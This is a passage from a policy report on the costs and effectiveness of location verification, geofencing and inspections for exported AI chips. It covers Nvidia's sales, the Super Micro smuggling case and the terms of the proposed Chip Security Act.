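Slowing a chip by mistake can disrupt training nearly as much as stopping it. A chip that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long to do its share, and the other chips may have to wait for it, so the operator would do better to remove it. But a slowdown gives the operator time to save a checkpoint before removing the chip, so the run need not lose completed work.

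Networking limits slow training much more than running finished models. One of Asad and Grunseid's test models had 41 billion parameters, and each training step took about 14 seconds on eight B200s without the protected mode. If several such groups of chips trained the model together and exchanged a full set of updates after every step, the updates would come to 82 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending them would take 82 seconds under the proposed limit of 1 GB per second on traffic leaving a group, so each step would take about six times as long even if the chips kept computing in the meantime. Compressing the updates or exchanging them less often would reduce the slowdown. A finished model that fits within one group would run at full speed.

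Limiting how many chips can work together could also slow lawful customers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing such a limit by encrypting the connections between chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly proposes encrypting the traffic so that only chosen GPUs could decrypt it. It estimates that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links, up to 900 GB per second, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

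The B200 results suggest a larger performance loss for training. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–12% loss with 16-bit numbers to encrypted communication between the GPUs, which includes delays that the 3% estimate leaves out. Dedicated circuits might reduce the loss. But if a geofence depended on encrypted links, lawful customers would lose some performance whenever their chips exchanged data, even if the geofence worked perfectly.

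## What would it cost to make such chips and sell them abroad?

Customers would bear the lost computing time, but chip makers and sellers would also have costs. The production costs are fairly easy to estimate and mostly small. Foreign sales could rise or fall by billions of dollars, but the evidence on this is poor.

### Making the chips

IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the same figure to the firmware update alone and counts the landmark servers separately. Chips such as the H100 already hold an attestation key, so the money would pay for writing, testing and distributing code. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to April 2026, or about $69 million a day, so even if the estimate were 50 times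 too low, the update would cost less than one day of that spending. The expense would matter more to a smaller chip maker, especially one whose chips lacked a suitable key.

Nvidia regularly designs new chips, so its engineers could add security circuits to one they were already planning. The extra cost would be their additional work and a little more silicon. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks, for instance, would take up about 0.5% of an H100. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, or more than $700 million for the newest manufacturing processes, but those figures cover the whole chip.

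A delay in sales would cost much more than the circuits. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, which is more than $8 billion a week. A rule that required new hardware before the next planned design was ready could delay the exported part of those sales for months. Nvidia would recover some of the money later, but chips lose value quickly as newer ones arrive.

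Tamper-resistant packaging adds parts, complicates cooling and may prevent repairs. Warranty costs give a rough sense of how much the repair problem could add. Nvidia set aside $720 million for warranty claims in the six months to July 2026, about 0.4% of its revenue. If sealed enclosures doubled that rate, the warranty cost of a GPU that sells for $30,000, a plausible price for a chip like the H100, would rise by $120, in addition to the cost of the enclosure.

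Makers could also load keys and firmware at a secure site, which would make it harder for a corrupt employee or subcontractor to interfere. Infineon, a German chip maker, studied this in 2020 and decided against it. Erik Wood, who works on product security there, told Semiconductor Engineering that doing the final programming and testing in isolated rooms at a subcontractor would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. The rooms and machines cost more to use, and Infineon would have had to promise a minimum quantity and keep the rooms and machines fully occupied.

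The percentage increase would be far below 150% for a data-centre GPU, because Infineon's extra $3 mainly covered handling each chip, and handling costs don't rise in proportion to the chip's price. On a $30,000 GPU, $3 is 0.01% of the price. A GPU would probably take longer to test than a microcontroller, but even a charge 100 times as large would add only 1%.

Infineon's alternative was to put a cryptographic key in each chip at its own factory. The buyer uses the key to confirm the chip's origin, then runs what Wood calls an "entrance exam" to check for anything unexpected left in its memory. Nvidia's newer chips already contain such keys, so Nvidia has presumably paid for part of the protection Infineon was pricing.

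| Change | Assumption | Added cost of a $30,000 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | $1 million spread over a million chips | $1 |
| Secure programming site | 1 to 100 times Infineon's charge | $3–300 |
| Security circuits in a planned chip | 0.5% more silicon | Under $150, plus design work |
| Sealed enclosure | Warranty costs double | $120, plus parts and cooling |

These figures are rough, but all of them are small compared with Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. According to CSIS, chip makers worry less about the technical cost than about how foreign customers would react.

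### What sellers would have to do

Today, a seller's involvement with a chip can end at delivery. Nvidia told investors that it has no physical control of its products after sale and must rely on its customers' and partners' compliance programmes. Under a location scheme, someone would have to update the register of chips after every resale, investigate missed or suspicious replies, and tell BIS about chips in the wrong place.

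The investigations need not require many people. Suppose sellers track a million exported chips, and each case of a chip going silent without explanation takes two hours to resolve. If only broken hardware caused silences, at the 0.45% annual rate from the Illinois data centre, there would be 4,500 cases a year, enough work for five people. If 4% of chips went silent each year, there would be 40,000 cases, enough work for about 45. Nvidia could easily afford that. But much of the record of where chips go is now lost at resellers, and a reseller with a dozen employees might find it hard to keep the records and answer BIS's questions.

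The legal risk probably matters more to sellers than the wages. Sellers largely escape responsibility for later diversion if they did not know about it, and a report that a server has left Malaysia would give them that knowledge. They would then have to act on it or explain why they had not. Investigators would welcome this, but sellers would have reason to want clear rules on how long they must follow a chip and what happens when a reseller three transactions away refuses to cooperate.

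Banks already have a similar duty. GeoComply and the American Security Fund (2026), in *The Chip Security Act*, point out that under US sanctions rules, companies offering online financial services are expected to know where their users are. US agencies have fined financial institutions billions of dollars over five years for serving people in sanctioned territories. The comparison suggests that companies can check locations on a large scale, but also shows that failure can be expensive.

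Geofencing would also make chips harder to resell. Under a reporting scheme, an owner in Malaysia who sold used chips to a lawful buyer in Poland would have to update the register. If the chips were geofenced, the licence issuer would also have to approve the new site before they would work there. Lenders who accept chips as collateral might therefore value them less. Nvidia has an interest in resale value too, because it has preliminary agreements with investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure and may support the residual value of some projects.

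An existing compliance rule costs more than any of these estimates. The US government requires the H200s it licenses for China to pass through the United States for inspection, which makes them subject to a 25% import tariff. On a $30,000 chip, the tariff would be about $7,500, and Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of it on to customers. A remote location check would avoid the trip through the United States.

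### The H20 dispute

The best-known case in which fears of tracking hurt sales is that of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue (Nvidia, 2025). When the US government began to require export licences for the chip that April, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

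Washington reversed course in July, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as citing American AI experts for the claim that the chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door or kill switch.

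The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, so it could probably take part in a location check if someone installed the software. That does not mean Nvidia was tracking H20s or could turn them off.

Hardly any sales followed. In August 2025, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased, according to Fortune (2025). By the time it filed its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia had earned only about $60 million under the new licences.

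Nvidia partly blames the US bills for lost H20 sales. It told investors that proposals for mandatory chip features had prompted Beijing's public questions, and that those questions discouraged customers from buying the chip. The timing makes some effect plausible, but Nvidia opposes such mandates and has not estimated how many sales it lost because of the questions.

Beijing had other reasons to keep the H20 out. In September 2025, its antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them products degraded to comply with US export controls. CSIS adds that Beijing has used earlier controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip makers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

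Washington began licensing small quantities of the H200, a far better chip, for sale to China in February 2026, and Beijing restricted those sales too, months after Nvidia's denial. The tracking bill was still before Congress, so suspicion of US chips could still have been a motive. But Beijing has restricted one American AI chip after another while paying for domestic ones, so it probably did not need a location check as a reason.

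| Cause | What happened | Amount on record |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Washington required licences for the H20 in April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge |
| Beijing's restrictions on the H20 | Chinese customers bought few of the chips Washington had licensed | About $60 million sold, against hopes of up to $5 billion in one quarter |
| Beijing's restrictions on the H200 | Nvidia could not sell all the chips it had licences for | $0.4 billion charge |
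| Proposed US location checks | Draft bills raised suspicion of Nvidia's chips | None |

(The rows should not be added together. A charge for unsold stock is not the same as lost revenue, and the proposed checks may have contributed to the H20 losses in the second row.)

On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final defence bill contained both the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The second aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both become law, the next year may be no easier to interpret, because critics may blame location checks for losses that the sales ban would have caused anyway.

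### What Nvidia still sells in China

Nvidia's China revenue depends heavily on how it is counted. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia received $7.9 billion from direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, 8% of its total and almost twice as much as a year earlier. This figure includes purchases by Chinese server builders even if the finished machines go to another country, as well as gaming and workstation chips, which Nvidia can still sell in China. For the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia's count by headquarters was $4.0 billion, whereas Fortune reported $2.8 billion from customers with a billing address in China.

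Sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres are much lower. Shipments of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or under $900 million, in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from that market. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, assuming no Chinese sales of data-centre computing products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

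That leaves few Chinese data-centre sales for location checks to damage. In August 2025, Jensen Huang put Nvidia's Chinese opportunity at $50 billion for the year if the company could offer competitive products, Fortune reported. Most of Nvidia's lost sales there result from the ban on its best chips and from Beijing's restrictions, and dropping location checks would not recover them.

Chinese rivals have gained from Nvidia's absence from China. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its AI chip production in 2026 and that Cambricon, a Chinese designer, was gaining momentum. It also judged that Huawei and other Chinese competitors were far behind American companies in quality and scale. Nvidia says that losing the Chinese market has helped its competitors gain more developers and customers, which they can use to challenge it elsewhere.

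### Would other buyers leave?

Critics expect the damage to spread beyond China. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that mandatory location tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. CSIS thinks buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe might look for suppliers they consider more neutral.

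There is some evidence for this, but it concerns export controls in general rather than geofencing. Those controls can stop a buyer from getting chips at all. Nvidia says that they have already led some foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors. It also warns that companies may "design-out" American chips to avoid the compliance work. These statements come from a list of risks that Nvidia prepared for investors, so they are weak evidence of how likely such losses are.

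CSIS draws a comparison with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying. Their reasons included rising costs, a wish for strategic autonomy and concern about US control through the aircraft's software. The last concern applies to geofencing and kill switches, but much less to a signed reply showing that a data centre is somewhere near Kuala Lumpur.

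Nvidia's sales show no sign so far that buyers are leaving. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier, although Congress had been considering location checks throughout that period. This is only weak evidence that buyers would accept the checks, because none had yet been required to. Nvidia's accounts would also be slow to show a problem, because many foreign data centres get their chips through server builders, and their purchases appear under the builder's country. In the quarter to July 2026, direct customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China provided only 1.3% of revenue.

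Nvidia was also short of supply. If a company in Indonesia had cancelled an order because of location checks, another customer would probably have bought the chips. A lasting loss of trust would hurt Nvidia more once supply caught up with demand.

Buyers have few alternatives to American chips. AMD and Intel are American, and the bill would cover their advanced chips too. Some of Nvidia's customers are designing their own processors, but this takes time and money, and American companies would have to follow the same rules when exporting them. CSIS names France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel as countries whose companies might benefit, but doesn't identify a chip that could replace Nvidia's best products. Huawei is the most obvious non-American alternative, but a buyer worried about government influence might not feel safer with a Chinese supplier. Buyers' threat to leave is therefore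 weak today, but could become stronger as rivals improve.

Disabling would give buyers a much stronger reason to leave. Suppose a company in Malaysia spends $1 billion on chips that lose their value evenly over five years, and sees a 1% chance each year that the US government will shut them down permanently. Its expected loss is about $25 million, or 2.5% of the price, and Nvidia could afford a discount of that size. But this calculation leaves out the business the company would lose if its data centre stopped, and a government that planned to run its hospitals or armed forces on the chips might refuse them at any price.

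Under a reporting scheme, the same company could face questions, an inspection and perhaps the loss of future licences. Those are serious consequences if the report is wrong, but the company can argue its case while its chips keep running. Speaking to Semiconductor Engineering, Tao Burga made a similar distinction, warning that whoever could shut down chips might do so unilaterally, even when the location data were inconsistent.

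Nvidia's warning to investors groups location tracking with remote disabling, describing "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms" that could disable or impair GPUs. The Chinese regulator also grouped them. Chip makers could reassure foreign buyers by keeping the two functions separate, for example by publishing the location code and letting outside experts confirm that it cannot halt a chip. This might persuade a cloud company in Malaysia, though probably not Beijing.

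### Would Washington approve more exports?

Supporters argue that location checks could increase sales. Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that the United States could "ship more chips to countries that are maybe semi-trusted" if it could verify that the chips stayed there. Kit Conklin calls this "trusted trade" in an Atlantic Council article and says it would let American companies export more without losing track of their chips.

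GeoComply and the American Security Fund make a vaguer version of the argument, promising "secure exports, trade, and diffusion" of American technology. GeoComply sells location services, so it could profit from a legal requirement to check where chips are. Conklin also works for Exiger, a risk and compliance company. The forecast of higher exports needs support from someone with less to gain, though neither interest makes the argument wrong.

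The logic is sound for countries where BIS mainly fears that chips will be moved. BIS gave that reason for extending the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries. Evidence that a Malaysian buyer's chips were still in Malaysia would address part of that concern, but BIS would still not know whether the buyer was renting them to a Chinese company.

Sales from a few additional export licences would easily cover the production costs. One licence for 10,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would bring in $300 million, 300 times the estimated cost of the firmware update. But the chip shortage that hides lost customers also limits this gain while it lasts, because Nvidia might simply send Malaysia chips that it would otherwise have sold in Texas.

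The larger doubt is whether BIS would relax its rules in return. Nvidia says the government already limits how foreign firms can build and rent out large clusters, through conditions on some licences, and might add tracking and throttling. Location checks could therefore become one more condition for exports BIS already approves. Washington also licensed H200 sales to China without waiting for location checks, which suggests that politics can matter more to approvals than how good the verification is.

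BIS could write this exchange into its rules. American companies in the five newly restricted countries already have an exemption, which BIS could extend to Malaysian or Brazilian companies that accept regular location checks and disclose who uses their chips. CSIS recommends something similar, a voluntary scheme in which firms that verify their end users get easier access to American technology. Without such an offer, sellers would take on the new duties with no assurance of extra sales.

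## How much smuggling would location checks detect for the money?

In a cost study published alongside *Tracking AI Chips*, CSET compared ping-based location checks with the older method of physical inspection. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never detected more chips per dollar than pings did.

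The scenarios behind this very one-sided result are combinations of assumptions, because no government has yet run ping-based checks on exported AI chips. Running millions of scenarios tests how much the answer changes within the chosen ranges, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. CSET is also less enthusiastic about pings than the result might suggest. In its main report, it calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

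### Why the cost estimates differ

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a whole software-only scheme would cost under $1 million over several years. Two years later, Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the firmware alone would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They cite the IAPS paper for both figures, even though the total over five years is about $13 million to $64 million.

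The servers probably account for most of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald's range works out to exactly $25,000 per server per year for 100 to 500 servers, the number Transformer attributes to IAPS. The 2024 paper's narrower task of ruling out restricted countries needs only several dozen, but even 40 servers at $25,000 each would use up $1 million in a single year. Spreading that budget over four years would leave only $6,250 per server per year, with nothing for programming. That might be enough to rent an ordinary cloud server, but hardly enough for one that someone has to guard against tampering.

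The higher figures are safer for planning, and they are still low. If a million exported chips took part, the most expensive server network would cost $12.50 per chip per year.

None of these estimates appears to include the cost of staff to follow up the results. If 4% of a million chips stopped responding each year, follow-up would require about 45 people. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $9 million a year, nearly as much as the largest server network.

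### What the comparison depends on

A rough calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Let *c* be the cost of a site visit, *p* the chance that smugglers have taken the site's chips, *h* the chance that the inspector notices, and *n* the number of chips that should be there. Then, for inspections,

cost per diverted chip found = *c* / (*p* × *h* × *n*).

For pings, it is the yearly cost of the whole system divided by the number of diverted chips it exposes.

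Suppose smugglers divert 1% of the participating chips each year, always taking every chip at a site, and each method exposes half of the diversions it could catch. A visit costs $20,000. The ping system uses the largest server network, the cost of its firmware update is spread over five years, and its follow-up staff grows in proportion to the number of chips. Apart from the server and firmware costs, these numbers are invented for illustration.

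| Method | Cost per diverted chip found |
|---|---|
| Pings, 1 million chips taking part | $4,300 |
| Pings, 100,000 chips taking part | $27,000 |
| Random inspections, 100 chips per site | $40,000 |
| Random inspections, 1,000 chips per site | $4,000 |
| Inspections of silent sites only, 100 chips per site | $2,000, plus the cost of the pings |

Pings are much more cost-effective than inspections when chips are scattered over many small sites, but at 1,000 chips per site the two methods are about equal, and at larger sites inspections would be cheaper. The claim that inspections never beat pings therefore holds for the ranges CSET simulated, but a regulator who already suspected one very large buyer might still do better to start with an inspection.

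A landmark server costs about the same whether it checks a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, while inspectors have to make more visits as the number of sites grows. CSET therefore expects the advantage of pings over inspections to increase as companies deploy more chips. For the same reason, a small pilot looks expensive per chip.

The definition of "detect" may matter even more. If an unanswered ping counts as a detection, the system catches nearly every participating chip that smugglers switch off or disconnect, but it also flags a great many chips that are silent for legitimate reasons. If a detection has to be confirmed, the result depends on the investigators, and inspectors actually make some of the detections credited to the ping system.

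The last row of the table assumes, as in the earlier example of silent shipments, that one silent site in five is a real diversion. A visit to a silent site is then 20 times as likely to find a diversion as a visit to a random one. This is a good argument for CSET's recommendation to run a ping system and supplement it with a few inspections.

Counting chips per dollar also leaves out some of the benefit. Feldgoise says the aim of enforcement is broadly to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling would be impossible. One confirmed diversion of 100 chips could lead investigators to a dealer who has moved 10,000. The checks would also force smugglers to spend money evading them, which would deter some smugglers, but Feldgoise calls the size of that effect unknowable.

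### Documents, cameras and couriers

Avellar and Grunewald rated the methods that BIS could put in place within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness | How a smuggler might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Forge the papers, or sell through a reseller |
| On-site inspection | High | Prepare replicas and false labels |
| Video inspection | Medium | Stage the scene or fake the video |
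| Random return request | High | Send a different chip with the right serial number |
| Ping-based check | High | Leave the ping unanswered |

In a documentary check, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each from the manufacturer to its final site through contracts, bills of lading and warehouse records. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already work this way. Software could read many of these records, so the check could be cheap. But following a chip through foreign resellers requires access to their records, so Avellar and Grunewald think the practical use is to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. Most known smuggling happens further along the supply chain.

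Video can come from fixed cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to watch nuclear material, or from an employee who walks through the data centre with a camera while an auditor gives directions. The main danger is a fake video feed generated by AI. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that sign their footage, placing them within view of one another, and making unpredictable requests, such as asking someone to hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. These precautions make a fake feed harder to produce but do much less against real video of a convincing replica.

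Randomly asking owners to return chips to an embassy saves the inspector a trip, but embassy staff have to store the chips securely and know how to recognise a fake. BIS could lend owners replacement chips while theirs were away. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Inspections and return requests both work well with small samples. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, a random sample of 60 will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, whether the site is supposed to hold 2,000 chips or 20,000. This works only if the inspector chooses the sample and the owner doesn't have time to prepare.

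The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way of securing chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the point is sound. With advance notice, a chip owner would mainly need to bring in something that looks like the missing equipment.

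### The Super Micro replicas

Prosecutors say this happened in the Super Micro case. The indictment, unsealed on 19 March 2026, charged three people, including the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) called the case Washington's highest-profile crackdown on this kind of smuggling. The $510 million worth of servers that the indictment traces to China allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Converge Digest.

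The defendants and their partners allegedly put non-working replicas of the servers in the Southeast Asian buyer's warehouses so that Super Micro's compliance staff would think the real ones were still there. The Commerce Department then arranged its own check for December 2025. Before that check, one defendant and a broker allegedly unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that surveillance cameras filmed them and that the replicas allegedly fooled the government's audit too. Avellar and Grunewald report that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

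If the allegations are true, the inspectors were wrong to rely on serial numbers on stickers, which don't reliably identify the equipment they are attached to. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet, look for signs of tampering on labels, and test whether the equipment works.

A signed reply from the chip would be a much better test. A replica without a working chip could not produce one, and a different genuine chip would sign with the wrong key. The inspector would need power, a suitable laptop and some time, but no landmark servers.

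Remote pings would have helped less at first and would have needed a deadline, because nobody expects a server to reply while it is still in its box. If BIS had required chips to report from their approved site within 60 days of delivery, the servers that allegedly left by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by about mid-July, five months before the Commerce Department's check. The buyer could reasonably have said for a few weeks that its data centre was not ready, but that would also have given an inspector good reason to visit and ask to see some of the servers running.

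### From an alert to a case

AI Frontiers describes a location alert as an early signal that would let BIS act faster and target its efforts better. The signal is useful only if the register of approved sites stays accurate through every resale. After an alert, someone has to contact the owner, rule out a broken server or a new internet route, and visit the site if the explanation is poor. If the chips are gone, investigators still need evidence of who moved them and who knew.

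IAPS points out that phone networks can check a phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones and refuse to connect it if it is listed. This penalizes the thief, who needs the network. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen, however, doesn't need BIS to operate, so it will keep running throughout the investigation unless it is geofenced.

The US can penalise foreign resellers because its export law continues to apply to the chips after a sale. BIS can impose civil penalties by itself. Criminal cases are slower because the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and then have the suspect extradited. Tech Policy Press argues that tracking chips would need vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive verification. The server estimates suggest that the infrastructure is affordable. Cooperation and verification are harder to secure with money, particularly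 in a country whose government is reluctant to admit American inspectors to its data centres.

If each of BIS's six export control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia visited one site a week for 50 weeks, they would make 300 visits a year. This is a high estimate, because the officers also have to deal with other controlled goods. If they visited only silent sites, and one in five of those had lost chips to diversion, about 60 visits would be to sites with diverted chips, compared with three if they chose sites at random and 1% of all sites had lost their chips.

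Paying the 45 people who follow up silent chips would take about 2% of the $450 million requested for BIS for fiscal 2027, and chip makers could pay for the servers. But Avellar and Grunewald describe the bureau's technology as outdated, and much of any new money may go to processing export licences rather than enforcing them. Feldgoise has pointed to staff shortages and bottlenecks in licensing too.

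Private auditors could make some of the visits. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit them, but no accreditation system exists yet. It would make sense to have one ready before the alerts begin, because if a long backlog builds up, smugglers would learn that chips can stop responding to location checks without consequence.

CSET proposes letting companies start with any method that meets its criteria, then having BIS decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. The testing would replace some of the cost model's assumptions with measurements, especially the share of legally held chips that stop responding and the time needed to explain each case.

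### Chips the checks cannot see

A chip cannot respond to a location check while it is packed in a crate. To cover part of this gap, US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments that they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a diversion in time to stop the shipment, but smugglers who repack the servers would leave behind any tracker hidden in the packaging. Trackers therefore suit shipments that investigators already have reason to suspect.

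Location checks also miss chips that lack the feature or whose owners have not turned it on. Nvidia's monitoring tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, according to Voltgrid News. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000.

The checks also wouldn't find the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably taken to China already, since their holders have no reason to install an update. BIS could still learn something about these chips by requiring foreign buyers to register what they bought in earlier years and have a sample of the chips sign a challenge. A company in Malaysia that bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 and can now produce only 300 would have to account for the rest. But many of the shell companies involved no longer exist, and registration would do little to trace the chips they bought.

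## What have US lawmakers and chip makers adopted?

As of 9 December 2026, no US law requires location verification for exported AI chips, and neither Congress nor Nvidia has adopted geofencing. Congress is close to requiring some check for diversion, though for many chips the check could be an in-person audit. Nvidia now says it will require location checks from some of its foreign customers.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

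The first plan came closer to geofencing than anything Congress has considered since. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips after their sale and for stopping them from booting up unless they were properly licensed under the export controls. The boot lock would have worked much like Petrie's operating licences. It was the harder part technically, and Foster told Reuters he wanted to ask chip makers, "How would you actually implement this?"

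The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) reached Congress on 15 May with four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, including Foster and the lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan. According to AGORA's *Chip Security Act*, a summary in a database of AI laws, the bill required location verification before export and made companies report diversion or tampering. It included no boot lock and left stronger mechanisms to a later assessment.

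The White House's July 2025 AI plan called for exploring location verification but did not commit anyone to using it. A redraft of the bill from the same month, on the U.S. House of Representatives website, allowed periodic on-site audits to count as a security mechanism. From that version on, an exporter could in principle comply with the bill without any location technology.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The softer terms probably helped. Separate votes in the full House and Senate would have taken time, so the sponsors looked for a larger bill to attach it to. Huizenga had already drafted an amendment to the previous year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the act did not become law that way.

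The sponsors tried again with the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Huizenga offered a new amendment to the House version in June. *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported on 15 July that the Senate version would also include the act, along with two other bills on chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December.

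The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and would require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Techkoll (2026) reported, in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, that on 9 December the bill was on its way to the House Rules Committee, with final votes in both chambers to follow. The president would then have to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act, which is part of this one, will probably become law.

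### Which chips, and what counts as a check

Huizenga's amendment of 28 June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets out the scheme in detail. The terms below are those of June, and negotiators may have changed them since.

The amendment covers the advanced chips that BIS already controls, computers containing them, and close equivalents, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes gaming cards, ordinary CPUs, network switches and every chip inside the United States, and it puts no duties on factories that make chips to another company's design.

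The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A server that a Malaysian company bought in 2025 would therefore not be covered while the company kept it, but it could be covered if the company lawfully sold it to another Malaysian firm.

Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism", which need not be part of the chip. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, could accept periodic audits or inventories at the approved site, or ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware. It could also approve any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, so new hardware could qualify.

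A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, would have the easier option of periodically declaring that all its chips were accounted for. It would have to show that it kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of them, including during repair and disposal. The amendment calls these declarations "attestations", but they are company statements, unrelated to a chip's cryptographic attestation. A large American cloud company could probably use this option to run a data centre in Malaysia without sending any pings.

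The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, for example pings for a little-known reseller in Malaysia and yearly audits for a German car maker. That flexibility makes sense because the risk of smuggling varies greatly between buyers. It also means that the act's effect depends heavily on the department's choices.

The amendment requires the mechanism to establish only whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another that the department names. This takes less precision than checking each chip's location against a register of approved sites. The mechanism would not have to detect that a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur had been moved to Jakarta, even though the move would break the terms of its licence. IAPS thought several dozen landmarks would probably be enough to rule out a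 few countries. The department would also have to study ways to detect illegal *access* to chips, but the requirement covers only diversion.

### Deadlines and reporting

If the president signed the June terms into law on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
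| Final rule, and mechanisms required for exports | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms, if it wants any | 2 years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

(Commerce would repeat the assessment in each of the following three years, so later requirements could come as late as 2033.)

Rehman considers these periods far too long and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter ones. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, about 280,000 more chips would reach China in the year before the rule took effect. But the deadlines are upper limits, as Rehman also points out, so the department could act sooner.

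The change to the verification requirement between March and June matters more than the dates. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires it only as far as is consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress, so the department could require little if it recommended little. The first rule could also use only techniques that were feasible when the act became law, which favours firmware and audits over sealed enclosures or new circuits.

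The duty to report diversion has weakened too. The 2025 bill required companies to report, whereas under the June terms the final rule "may" include such a duty, and the department would decide after public comment who has to report. The duty would be broad if the department imposed it. A company would have to tell BIS whenever its mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This would cover chips that don't respond to pings, so a smuggler could no longer escape notice just by leaving pings unanswered.

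The act would give BIS new powers to verify the location and ownership of exported chips and to record where each one is and who uses it. BIS could demand this information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips, and any violation would count as a violation of export law. These terms would allow BIS to hold a list of every covered chip abroad, though the Center for AI Safety maintains that the act "does not permit government surveillance".

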